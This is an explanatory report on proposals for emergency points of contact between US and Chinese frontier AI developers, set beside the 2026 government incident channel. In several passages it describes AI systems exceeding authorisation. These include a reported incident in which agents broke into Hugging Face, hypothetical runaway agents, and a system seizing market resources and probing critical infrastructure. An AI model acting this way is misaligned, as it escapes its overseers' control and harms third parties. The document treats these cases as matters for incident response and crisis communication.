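# Emergency points of contact between American and Chinese AI companies

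## What an emergency contact between AI companies would be

Nearly all of the few companies that train the most capable artificial intelligence models are in the United States or China. They compete for customers and engineers, and their governments treat the technology as a source of national power. Some incidents would still involve companies in both countries. An AI system that an American company is testing could break into a Chinese company's computers, or the reverse, and a thief who copies a model in one country can put it online in the other the same day. Whoever noticed first would need to reach someone at the other company who could act.

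A point of contact is a named person or duty desk that an outside party can reach at any hour about an emergency. The idea is that American and Chinese frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability, should share such contacts with one another. For example, Alibaba and OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind ChatGPT, would each know whom to call at the other. These company contacts differ from the government channel for AI incidents that Washington and Beijing agreed in September 2026 to establish.

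Most published proposals concern governments. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, gives companies a larger role than most proposals do. It advises the US government to work closely with frontier developers when preparing for talks with the Chinese government, because nobody knows the products better. This reason is even stronger in an emergency, when the person who can stop a program or recognise a stolen file almost certainly works for a company.

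### The four elements

A telephone number would be of little use unless the two companies had agreed in advance who holds the contact, which events justify using it, what the caller says, and what reply the caller can expect. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, raised two of these points about the government channel in November 2026, when he asked whether the agreement defines an incident and "who sits at each end".

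A company's security response team, which receives and acts on reports of flaws and attacks, is the natural holder of the emergency contact role. The Frontier Model Forum is the industry body through which leading Western AI developers share safety and security information. Its brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes how information fails to reach the people who most need it when nobody is clearly responsible for receiving it. Whoever holds the role also needs the authority to wake an engineer and a way to check who is calling. Without that check, an attacker could pose as OpenAI and persuade Tencent to shut down a customer's servers.

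The trigger for a call is harder to settle. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, two specialists on China and technology expect different thresholds for the government channel. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's trigger would prompt calls early, and perhaps often, rather than after such harm had already begun. For companies the earlier threshold looks better, since a call between two engineers carries less diplomatic weight than one between two governments. It can still be set too low, because the Forum's warning that broad definitions in legal reporting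 produce so many reports that the serious ones get lost also applies to a duty desk.

The message should be short enough to send before anyone understands what went wrong. The caller needs to say which system or model is involved, when the trouble began, how the other side can recognise it, whether it is still going on and what help the caller wants. The Forum observes that reports are unreliable when deadlines assume the investigation is already finished, and the caller can avoid that problem by leaving the cause for later. A short message also limits how much a company reveals about its technology, which is one of Carnegie's worries about the official talks.

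The reply is the easiest element to forget. At a minimum, the receiving desk would acknowledge the call within an agreed time, then say whether it has looked into the warning and whether it will act. It need not promise help or admit anything. Without a commitment to reply, the caller cannot tell a refusal from an unread message and does not know whether to go to the authorities instead. Many software companies publish an address where anyone can report a security flaw, and a warning could be sent there, but the company normally hasn't agreed with a particular rival on what should trigger a warning or committed to answering that rival.

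### Notification, sharing, reporting and response

An emergency contact between companies is for notifications, which are short, voluntary warnings that an incident has happened or is under way. Notifications are easy to confuse with other kinds of safety communication, and the Forum wrote its May 2026 brief largely because people use the terms interchangeably.

The Frontier Model Forum uses "information sharing" to mean a continuing exchange of safety knowledge among developers, researchers, governments and civil society. Information flows in all directions, mostly before anything has gone wrong. The exchange depends on trust and quickly becomes less valuable if participants fear a regulator, a competitor or a lawsuit. The Forum runs such a scheme under a voluntary agreement its members signed in March 2025. So far it covers Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.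 These companies may share information with one another about weaknesses in models, threats of unauthorised access or manipulation, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Recipients may use the information only for listed safety and security purposes.

Incident reporting is much more formal. When an event meets defined criteria, a company files a report with a designated authority, usually under a legal duty, and the information flows one way. Incident response is the work of containing the incident and repairing the damage in real time. The affected developer's technical, legal and security staff lead this work, and outside lawyers, forensic specialists and, in serious cases, government agencies may join them.

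The Forum's scheme has no separate category for a warning from one company to another, which shares features with all three existing categories. Like a legal report, it is prompted by a specific event, and like information sharing, it is voluntary. It also has to be as fast as incident response, because it is meant to start a response at the second company. Suppose a developer discovers that its software has entered a Chinese firm's servers. It might notify the firm within the hour while its own engineers work on containment, file any report the law requires in the following days, and tell other developers months later what it learned.

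Keeping these apart matters in practice. The Forum cautions that if taking part in a sharing arrangement exposes companies to reporting duties, they will rationally share less. The problem is worse for an urgent warning. An engineer in San Francisco who suspects that calling Hangzhou will trigger a reporting deadline in Washington will want to ask a lawyer first, and a lawyer probably won't be available at night. Receiving a warning is also separate from acting on it. A company can set up a desk that takes in every warning and still lack the people and procedures to respond, as the Forum points out about reporting bodies.

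### A runaway agent

*A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* argues that American officials would need to reach technically capable Chinese counterparts quickly in emergencies such as a malfunctioning autonomous AI system or a stolen model spreading across global networks. Its recommendations predate the September agreement and concern only governments.

An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks on computers by itself, running programs and logging in to services as a human employee might. A runaway agent is one that acts on real computer systems in ways its developer did not authorise and has not yet stopped. This has already happened in cases where the company affected was not Chinese, most visibly in July 2026, when nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers publish and download models.

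If the target had been in China, the Chinese company might have been the victim, with an intruder in its servers and no idea whose it was. Or it might have been unharmed but in control of something the agent was using to attack a third party, such as a rented machine or a customer account. In the first case, the caller would warn the company and describe the intruder. In the second, the caller would ask it to suspend a particular account and provide enough evidence to justify doing that to a customer.

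In the first hour, only the developer's engineers would know which network addresses and access keys the agent had used, what task they had given it, whether their attempt to shut it down had worked, and whether other copies were running. The counterpart's engineers, unlike the developer's, could see which of their own machines the agent had reached and what it had changed or copied, and only they could cut it off from inside.

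The record of what the agent was told to do can also help show that an incident was not an attack. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted by The Straits Times, wrote that it is unclear how either government would assure the other that "a deliberate attack was not underway". An official can only assert this, but an engineer can send the agent's instructions and a log of its steps, which the receiving team can compare with its own log. This falls short of proof because a company could forge a log, but the forgery would have to match records the forger has never seen. A company contact helps only with accidents, since nobody would call a rival to announce a deliberate attack. Melanie Sisson of Brookings, speaking to VOA about the government channel, also distinguishes accidents and unexpected behaviour from deliberate attacks that use AI.

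### A leaked model

A trained model's weights are the numbers that make it up. Anyone with the weights and powerful enough computers can run the model without its developer. A leaked model is one whose weights have left the developer's control through theft or error.

Here the counterpart is less likely to be a victim, at least at first. It may be hosting copies unknowingly because a customer has stored the files on its cloud service or uploaded them under another name. Or it may see the first misuse, for instance when attacks on its own systems show a skill that no publicly available model has. The developer's engineers could provide details for recognising the files, such as their exact size and digital fingerprints (short codes computed from a file's contents). They could also describe patterns in the model's output that would identify it even after someone had altered the files, and they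 would know what the model can do without its safeguards. The host's engineers could search their storage, remove any copies they found and see which accounts had downloaded them.

Notifying another company cannot recall a leaked model, which persists for as long as one person keeps a copy. A runaway agent is different because the incident can end when the last machine running it stops. For a leak, notification can at most reduce the number of copies and give some time to prepare.

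### The developers, and two meanings of "leak"

The leading American developers in late 2026 are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. The Chinese list is longer and changes more often. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* divides it into large technology groups (Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok) and start-ups such as DeepSeek and Zhipu. The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* adds Moonshot AI and calls Zhipu by its international name, Z.ai.

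American models are ahead of Chinese ones. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reports that in late November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led a widely used index of model performance with 65 points, while the best Chinese entry, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47. 80,000 Hours puts the gap at about six and a half months. But a company's computing infrastructure may matter more than its models' rank when choosing an emergency contact. Alibaba and Tencent rent out computing power to other businesses, as Google, Amazon and Microsoft do, so an agent or a stolen file is more likely to turn up on their servers than on those of a start-up with a better model.

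The larger difference is that most of the leading Chinese developers, as 80,000 Hours points out, publish the weights of their best models for anyone to download, while the American companies generally keep theirs private. If an outsider obtains the weights of Anthropic's strongest model, they have been stolen, and the company has lost control of something it meant to guard. But an outsider who has the weights of a typical Chinese model probably just downloaded them, so a Chinese engineer who hears that a model's weights are circulating online might reasonably not see that as an emergency.

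The contrast is becoming less simple. DeepSeek published a summary of its risk policy on 3 December 2026, and Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, explains how it treats the release of weights separately from access through DeepSeek's own website and programming interface. After release the company has less control over how others use the model, and the safeguards on its servers do not travel with the weights. DeepSeek therefore tests every model that it plans to release without those safeguards, and sorts it into one of three levels in each area of risk:

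- L1: less capable than the strongest model whose weights are already public. DeepSeek may release the weights once the model passes the applicable safety assessment.
- L2: as capable as that model or more so, but below the best models that companies keep behind controlled access. Release requires further risk analysis, strict safeguards and approval by an internal ethics committee.
- L3: level with those controlled models or beyond them. Release also requires evidence of a sufficient margin of safety, and otherwise does not go ahead.

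If an L1 model escaped a week before its launch, DeepSeek would be embarrassed, but if an L3 model escaped while the committee was still deliberating, it would be a leak in the full American sense. A trigger that both sides could apply would therefore have to require both that the weights are outside the developer's control and that the developer had decided against releasing them or had not yet decided.

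Open release also complicates the case of a runaway agent. American companies build products on Chinese models. Airbnb's customer service agent, for example, uses Alibaba's Qwen (Maxwell, 2026, *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks*). If such an agent ran out of control on the American company's own machines, Alibaba could not stop it and might not know it existed. The useful call would be to whoever was running the agent. Alibaba's engineers could still explain the model's weaknesses, and that knowledge may be in wide demand, since roughly 70% of derivative models on Hugging Face are based on Chinese ones, according to Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*.

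Chinese openness may not last. Meinhardt and Nong (2025), in *Beyond DeepSeek*, find that state support has played a substantial part in it and see no guarantee that this support will continue. On the Trivium China Podcast, Kendra Schaefer, who follows Chinese technology policy, suggested that a major security incident could change Beijing's mind about openness, and that its conduct over COVID-19 points to a government that would close itself off rather than share what had happened. She was speaking of the state, but a company under such a government would find it harder to use an emergency contact just when "leak" had come to mean the same thing in both countries.

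### Whether any such contact exists

Searches of English-language sources up to 4 December 2026 found no standing emergency line between an American and a Chinese frontier developer. One could still exist, because the searches did not cover Chinese-language sources or the companies' own security pages. Two security teams could also have exchanged numbers privately, and they would have had little reason to publicize it.

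The nearest thing to such a contact on public record involves a Chinese organisation that is not a developer. In October 2026 a delegation from Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety group, visited OpenAI's headquarters and briefed technical staff and other employees on China's approach to AI safety. Maxwell, citing Politico, adds that Google DeepMind has taken part in discussions hosted by Concordia. Such visits may well produce useful acquaintances. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment said the same of government dialogues in Axios' *What U.S.–China cooperation on AI could look like* in 2024, where he noted that participants "learn who you need to call in an emergency". However, Concordia cannot suspend an account at Alibaba or search Tencent's storage, and the description of the visit mentions no duty desk or agreed trigger.

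American developers have gone further with one another. Besides the Forum's sharing scheme, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind spent several weeks in late summer discussing how to coordinate on safety, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*, Asianet Newsable's summary of a Bloomberg report. Two senators, Jim Banks and Adam Schiff, have proposed a narrow antitrust exemption to let AI companies share information about loss of control over AI systems and about cyber or biological threats. It would also cover information about attempts by Chinese companies to extract data, so American developers would be warning one another about those companies too.

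## The proposals and what they ask of companies

American developers have begun to arrange ways to warn one another, but the proposals for emergency contact with China seldom give companies as large a role. In these proposals, companies provide information or advice but are hardly ever the points of contact.

### A hotline on the Cold War model

*The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl 2024) proposes a line between the two governments for incidents involving civilian or military AI. Christian Ruhl, who manages a fund concerned with global catastrophic risks, published the article in the American outlet Lawfare a few weeks after American and Chinese officials met in Geneva to discuss AI. He modeled the line on two agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union. The Hotline Agreement of 1963 gave the leaders a direct link after the Cuban missile crisis had shown that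 ordinary diplomatic messages were too slow. The Accidents Measures Agreement of 1971 stressed using that link for nuclear accidents and also covered warnings of planned missile launches.

The contact would be between the two governments, which would either set up a new line or agree to discuss AI incidents on existing ones. Ruhl illustrates the triggers with two scenarios. In one, an American autonomous weapon loses its connection to its swarm in the South China Sea, and the US military wants to tell the Chinese military that the weapon's actions are unintended. In the other, China learns that a leading civilian laboratory in a third country has trained a very advanced AI system, which is now accumulating resources on the world's stock markets and trying to get into systems linked to critical infrastructure. China calls the United States, and the two may have only minutes to act.

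The message in the South China Sea case is little more than a sentence of reassurance. Ruhl also proposes that the governments notify each other of major training runs and new military systems that use AI. He specifies no duty to reply, although he recognizes the danger of silence. China has ignored crisis lines before, and he writes that setting up a hotline won't be enough unless both sides use it.

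The call about the stock markets does not include the laboratory, which is odd, because its engineers probably know best how to stop the system. Officials in Washington and Beijing would have only minutes, and they would have to find somebody at the laboratory before they could do much. Under the proposal, companies would only report to their own government. Ruhl points out that an executive order President Biden signed in 2023 already required American firms to tell Washington about large training runs. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, so if Washington promised today to notify China of such runs, it would need another way to learn about them.

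### A notification channel between civilian agencies

*A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* describes the roles in more detail. Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, wrote it after President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. Under their proposal, the State Department would run the American end of the channel, with technical support from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's main technical contact with frontier developers. China's Foreign Ministry would run the Chinese end together with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's leading AI regulator.

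Each pair brings together diplomats and people who deal with AI companies daily. CAISI has agreements to test major American developers' models before release, and the CAC oversees the security assessments of Chinese ones. Elmgren and Koh prefer civilian agencies because they expect a political quarrel to disrupt a military line sooner than a civilian one. They present the arrangement as one option among several, and consider letting the CAC lead on the Chinese side, which would involve its technical experts more directly in the call.

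They would reserve the channel for incidents, defined as single events in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and calls for an urgent, large-scale response. This excludes slow deterioration in a model's performance, and clearly hostile acts by a state would go through other channels. A three-tier framework, which borrows the Frontier Model Forum's distinctions between sharing, reporting and response, would govern when the two sides use the channel and how it operates in each case. On its own, the definition suits governments but leaves out events that matter to a company. If an American company's AI agent got into a Tencent server and only read some files, Tencent would want to know that night, even though the event wouldn't call for a large-scale response.

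The agencies would send factual, technical information on a shared template, which Elmgren and Koh suggest adapting from existing schemes such as the OECD's common reporting framework for AI incidents. The messages would leave out questions of blame, intelligence and wider disputes about AI policy. The receiving government would have no enforceable obligations, because the channel would be voluntary and used only for communication. Elmgren and Koh rely instead on habit, which the two sides would build by exchanging messages regularly outside emergencies. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) likewise calls for "a habit of talking". Such a habit would help, but the channel would still lack an agreed deadline for acknowledging a message.

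For companies, the weakness of the design is that a warning from one developer must pass through several government bodies to reach the other. Suppose an American developer's agent is loose in a Chinese company's cloud. The developer tells CAISI, CAISI brings in the State Department, the State Department contacts the Foreign Ministry, the ministry passes the warning to the CAC, and the CAC looks for the right person at the company. That takes five handovers, compared with one for a direct call, and any of the five may have to wait for somebody to wake up or approve a text. Giving the CAC the lead would remove one handover.

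Elmgren and Koh criticise the existing government lines as slow and short of expertise (the military one needs 48 hours' notice before a call), and their channel ought to be faster and more expert. But their recommendations cover only the link between the two governments. Communication between each government and its own companies would depend on domestic reporting systems, which Elmgren and Koh call underdeveloped.

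They would build the channel without waiting for those systems to mature, because that may take too long. Paul Triolo, however, told VOA that each government would first need a system requiring its major AI companies to report serious incidents, and that the two governments could then agree on a threshold for notifying each other. He also thought the work would probably need dedicated technical staff, perhaps in existing safety institutions. Triolo is right that a government cannot pass on incidents it hasn't heard about, but some warnings need not wait for a law, since a company can voluntarily warn its own government or a foreign company.

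### Industry representatives at the table

Elmgren returned to the subject in September 2026 with a different co-author, Godek. Their paper, *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, proposes a standing forum modeled on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the two countries' armed forces discuss safety at sea. The countries would use the forum to develop shared definitions of AI risks and incidents, exchange information routinely, set procedures for notifying each other of incidents, and consult after them. A coordinating group would have several subgroups, and Godek and Elmgren want these to include industry representatives alongside technical officials and cybersecurity representatives.

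This goes further than the earlier IAPS text, in which companies deal with CAISI and CAISI deals with everyone else, but it still does not give companies an emergency contact. The forum would decide who holds the contact, what triggers a call, what the caller sends and what the receiver must do in response when it writes the notification procedures. A company with a seat could argue for a lower threshold for calls, or for a list of company duty desks as an annex to the governments' own list. It could also bring its logs to the review after an incident, when both sides want to know what an agent did. Much depends on whom the companies send, because a director of government affairs, the obvious choice for a meeting in Beijing, would be little help to an engineer looking for a counterpart at night.

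People from industry in the two countries already meet in unofficial talks, which diplomats call Track II. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025) came out of the eighth meeting in one such series, which brought together former officials and experts from universities, think tanks and industry in Beijing. Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat writing for the newsletter ChinaTalk, cites a count by Concordia AI of twelve Track II dialogues between China and the West. *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023) sets out best practices for the organisers of such events. Engineers from the two countries therefore have many opportunities to meet, but a contact made this way may have changed jobs or switched off their phone by the time of an emergency.

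### The 48-hour memo

*Proposing A Bilateral U.S.-China Frontier AI Incident Reporting System*, a short policy memo, gives developers a formal role. It appears on a personal website with no author's name, date or institution, so it has little authority, but its ideas are worth considering on their merits. It probably dates from before June 2025 or soon after, because it refers to the US AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department renamed CAISI that month.

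Under the memo's scheme, governments would report an incident within 48 hours, through secure national points of contact that already exist. They would do so when an AI system had caused any of the following:

- death or serious harm to more than one person
- economic losses of more than $200,000
- a serious breach or disruption of critical infrastructure for over an hour

The report would include a model card (a developer's standard description of its model), describe the failure and how far it has been contained, summarize the impact and list the follow-up measures. Reporting would be voluntary, confidential and free of penalties. A working group of developers from both countries would review the reports to provide oversight and keep the process fair.

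The working group is the memo's best idea because engineers from rival companies would examine the same failure together, though they would do so after the event. Elmgren and Koh criticize the military line for the same 48-hour delay, and a runaway agent could do most of its damage in less time. The thresholds all measure harm that an AI system has already done, so a thief could copy an American model and post it on a Chinese server without triggering a report until somebody used it to hurt people or break something. The $200,000 threshold is also low for a large business, and a fairly ordinary software fault at a bank could exceed it.

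The memo is also based on the premise that neither country has a national system for reporting AI incidents. That was wrong about China, or soon became so. According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), only China and the European Union had adopted reporting mandates for general-purpose AI by July 2025. China was therefore closer than the United States to the domestic reporting that Triolo considers necessary.

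### Appeals by and to the companies

Explicit proposals for contact between an American and a Chinese developer are hard to find, though a wider search, especially in Chinese, might turn some up. The most prominent recent appeals from inside the American industry either limit coordination to companies in democracies or are directed at the US government.

*We Must Pace the Frontier*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), calls for slower improvement in AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* sets out his plan. Developers would give teams of outside evaluators permanent access much like an employee's, and the evaluators would report incidents, among other duties. Frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits on the rate of unchecked progress.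 The United States and other democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Amodei thus leaves dealings with China to governments, which fits his view of the country. He supports restrictions on chip exports to China and stronger protection against model theft, and The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* quotes his belief that a Chinese lead in AI would pose "grave danger". These positions don't rule out an emergency contact, since a company trying to stay ahead of DeepSeek can still want to reach it when a dangerous agent is on DeepSeek's servers.

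Employees took a similar position in July 2026 in an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counted 1,224 signatories from frontier developers and noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed it. According to Fortune (2026), the signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing progress. They make no request of their counterparts at Chinese AI companies, though they may well include people who would have to take an emergency call.

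*AI race needs a brake pedal*, a 2026 opinion article in The Korea Times, recommends starting with voluntary pledges between laboratories on independent evaluation of models, then moving to binding rules and an international enforcement body. It also calls for collective monitoring of incidents, with protocols for a crisis. A pledge to exchange contact details for duty desks would fit naturally with those measures.

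Chinese specialists are also open to communication about incidents. Concordia AI collected their views in its May 2026 newsletter, *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), warned that people could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. She considered a sweeping framework for cooperation unrealistic and preferred narrow measures where both sides clearly share a risk, including technical exchanges on safety testing, joint or parallel exercises, and communication mechanisms for AI incidents. Her colleague Sun Chenghao wanted the two countries to assess risks that cross borders, such as loss of control over AI agents. An article from Tsinghua CISS suggests organising the renewed dialogue around misuse by non-state actors, malfunctions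 of advanced systems and systemic risks. These recommendations concern relations between the two countries, and none of the experts, as Concordia summarises them, asks companies to call one another.

Cai Cuihong of Fudan University also favours incident reporting, crisis communication and early warning, but she wants exchanges to be reciprocal and says that China would not accept being "folded passively" into frameworks that the United States defines alone. A message template from the Frontier Model Forum would face that objection even if its contents were sensible, because the Forum's sharing scheme so far covers only American developers. Cai also opposes a closed club of a few technological powers, whereas Elmgren and Koh want only two members because a small number keeps coordination simple and competing agendas out. This disagreement seems manageable for duty desks, since two companies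 can exchange numbers this year and add a French or Indian company later.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together leading scientists from China and the West, have provided more of a reason for emergency contacts than a design for them. Ruhl quotes their 2024 statement from Beijing, which warned that unsafe AI may pose catastrophic or even existential risks within our lifetimes. The quoted passage contains no request that developers warn one another.

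### What the companies have promised

Developers in both countries have signed public safety commitments, but these do not include a duty to warn. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and China's Zhipu, promised to define which risks they would consider intolerable and to publish how they manage those risks. They also agreed to work toward sharing information, and to give trusted actors, such as their home governments, details that they could not make public. A foreign developer might conceivably count as a trusted actor, but no company is obliged to treat it as one. The signatories did not agree on a deadline for warnings or a list of contacts.

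Seventeen Chinese companies made voluntary commitments of their own in December 2024, coordinated by the AI Industry Alliance of China. According to China Daily, the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review by experts from many countries, highlighted these commitments. They mainly cover the companies' own practices, such as testing models, protecting data and being open about how models work, and don't require companies to warn a developer abroad. A company on either side could therefore keep all of its promises without telling a rival about a runaway agent in the rival's servers.

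Companies also lack a common benchmark for what is serious. According to the Korea Times article, nine of the twelve leading AI companies have set their own thresholds for when a model is powerful enough to need extra caution. An engineer who reports that a stolen model has crossed her company's highest threshold may therefore have to explain what that means before the other side can judge how worried to be.

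The two industries also differ in how much they disclose. The American Security Project's *AI Threat Reporting Practices in the U.S. and China* (2025) reviewed thirty AI companies and found that 60% of the American ones published detailed information on novel risks involving their products or customers, while none of the Chinese ones did. The organisation is hardly neutral, since it links Chinese AI investment to a military strategy, and DeepSeek has since published a summary of its risk policy. A company that publishes little may also be willing to give a private warning. Still, a Chinese duty desk has probably had less practice than its American counterpart in describing its own failures to outsiders.

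### Direct calls and government control

Speed and expertise are the main reasons to let companies call one another. Each handover between agencies takes time and passes a technical message through people who may not understand it. The number of agencies makes this worse. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists nine American bodies or groups of bodies that could contribute to the governance of frontier AI. None of them is clearly responsible for model evaluation, release decisions or risk-reduction diplomacy with China. Beijing has a similar problem, with regulators, ministries, security services and the armed forces all involved. The Straits Times lists the lack of private-sector involvement as one of the challenges for the alert system that Washington proposed in September.

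A direct contact between companies would also be partly separate from the bargaining between governments. Scott Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, recalls that in Geneva in 2024 the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese side brought foreign policy experts who wanted export controls lifted. Americans still differ in what they expect from talks, and Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* contrasts two views. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants agreements placing some constraints on China's AI development and modest ones on America's, whereas Triolo hopes for a mechanism to manage crises. Negotiators who are arguing about chips or limits on models may be tempted to treat an incident line as a concession, or to stop answering it in protest.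 Two security teams have less reason to do that, although a company that depends on its government's goodwill would certainly notice tension between the two governments.

Kimmel accepts that much of the key expertise lies outside policy circles, including in frontier laboratories, but he wants governments to keep the authority to decide and to consult companies through public comments before talks begin. He bases his view of what is achievable partly on a poll. Seven former US officials with experience of US–China dialogues, and six people from unofficial talks or AI safety work, rated twelve possible topics for feasibility and value. The former officials gave a better than even chance of productive dialogue to only two topics, nuclear risk and the use of new AI models to close security holes in open-source software. The unofficial group was more hopeful about nearly every topic.

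Thirteen people, most of them from one man's professional contacts, are too small and narrow a sample to settle much. Still, the sceptical group made a striking exception for software security, which company security response teams handle every day.

The simplest argument for government control is that companies have limited authority. A company can suspend an account or search its own storage without asking an official, but it cannot order a telecoms operator to cut a connection or assure Beijing on Washington's behalf that no attack is under way.

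Private warnings also raise a problem of accountability because, as Singer reminds officials, companies have interests of their own. A developer whose agent has damaged a Chinese firm's systems may prefer to settle the matter quietly between engineers, and the firm may agree if its own defences would look bad. Neither government would then learn of an incident that might have led it to change its rules.

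National security is harder to deal with, because an honest warning can reveal sensitive information. Singer says participants in the official talks should not explain how they get models to disclose sensitive data, or share specialised knowledge in fields like biology that could increase the danger. An engineer trying to explain in the middle of the night how dangerous a stolen model is might easily share such knowledge. Triolo told VOA he thinks the government channel's durability will depend on how it protects sensitive information.

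These objections apply more to an unsupervised line between companies than to direct calls in general. Governments can keep the decision, as Kimmel wants, without an official on the call. They could decide beforehand which facts a developer may send, such as network addresses and file fingerprints, and require it to copy the message to CAISI or the CAC simultaneously. The engineers would avoid the handovers, and the officials would have a record. But both governments would have to agree on the list of permitted facts, which would bring back some of the bargaining.

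Some incidents would be too large for such an arrangement. Melanie Sisson of Brookings told VOA that if an incident affected nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure, communication should quickly reach the leaders of both countries. A company's duty desk would have to hand the matter to its government at once while still answering the other side's technical questions.

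## The 2026 US–China government channel and the older crisis lines

A company that hands an emergency to its government needs that government to be able to reach the other one. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for this, but its scope and operation were still unclear when the two presidents met again in November, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Earlier crisis lines between the two governments have had mixed results.

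### From Beijing to Shenzhen

The Chinese government listed a new government dialogue on AI among the formal outcomes of President Trump's visit in May 2026. The US government issued no parallel statement, which Asia Society took as an early sign that the two governments were unequally prepared.

American and Chinese officials had already tried a government channel on AI once, in Geneva in May 2024, but it did not outlast the Biden administration. Asia Society says this was mainly because generalist diplomats and National Security Council officials ran it, rather than institutions with technical knowledge of frontier models and authority over them. In Lima in late 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. That was the two countries' only concrete understanding on AI until September 2026.

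The subject came up again shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington. Curi and Caputo (2026), in *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says*, reported on 16 September that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was willing to discuss shared AI risks at talks that weekend. Bessent met China's senior economic official, He Lifeng, in New York, and told reporters on 20 September that the United States had proposed a notification system for AI incidents that could threaten national security. The Straits Times noted that he did not explain how it would work. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's account of the 24 September meeting, *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), reports that Xi supported further dialogue on AI and joint efforts against its misuse, but his remarks on AI do not mention an incident line.

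The White House announced the agreement late on Friday 25 September in a fact sheet on the visit, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). Earlier that day, Kelly and colleagues had described the summit as ending without a formal AI agreement. CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* reported that Beijing did not immediately comment. Beijing published its own list of eight results on Saturday.

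Bessent said more about the purpose in a speech to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes his hope that the dialogue would "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release, and said they had agreed to set up a direct channel to alert each other to serious incidents.

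Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer communication and coordination to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) adds that the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for the wider relationship. The published accounts do not make clear whether the AI dialogue promised for November had its own session or was part of this meeting.

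Progress on the incident channel is no clearer. The Straits Times reported from Shenzhen that the two sides had agreed "in principle to explore" a notification mechanism, which is weaker than the September promise to establish one. The difference may just be loose phrasing by the journalist, but it is consistent with the fact that no operator or starting date has been announced.

According to a late November VOA report, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had also agreed at the meeting that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks included this. Presidents can rely on an unwritten understanding, but an incident channel needs written instructions because the official who answers it won't have attended the talks.

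The presidents expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they will have to divide their attention between the channel and trade. On 16 November Washington announced new limits on Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in overseas data centres, and Beijing threatened countermeasures. The two countries' trade truce expires on 10 January 2027. In The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero says Xi's team needs to "negotiate night and day" before Miami to stop further export controls. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told the same newspaper that a key measure of success would be whether the leaders' earlier agreements became working arrangements.

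### The two texts and what they leave open

Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) reproduces the American fact sheet with light editing, and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese list. Each has only a few lines on AI.

| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
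| Subject of the talks | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incident line | A bilateral communication channel for SI incidents | A bilateral communication channel for AI incidents |
| Agreed term | "Super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" | None mentioned |

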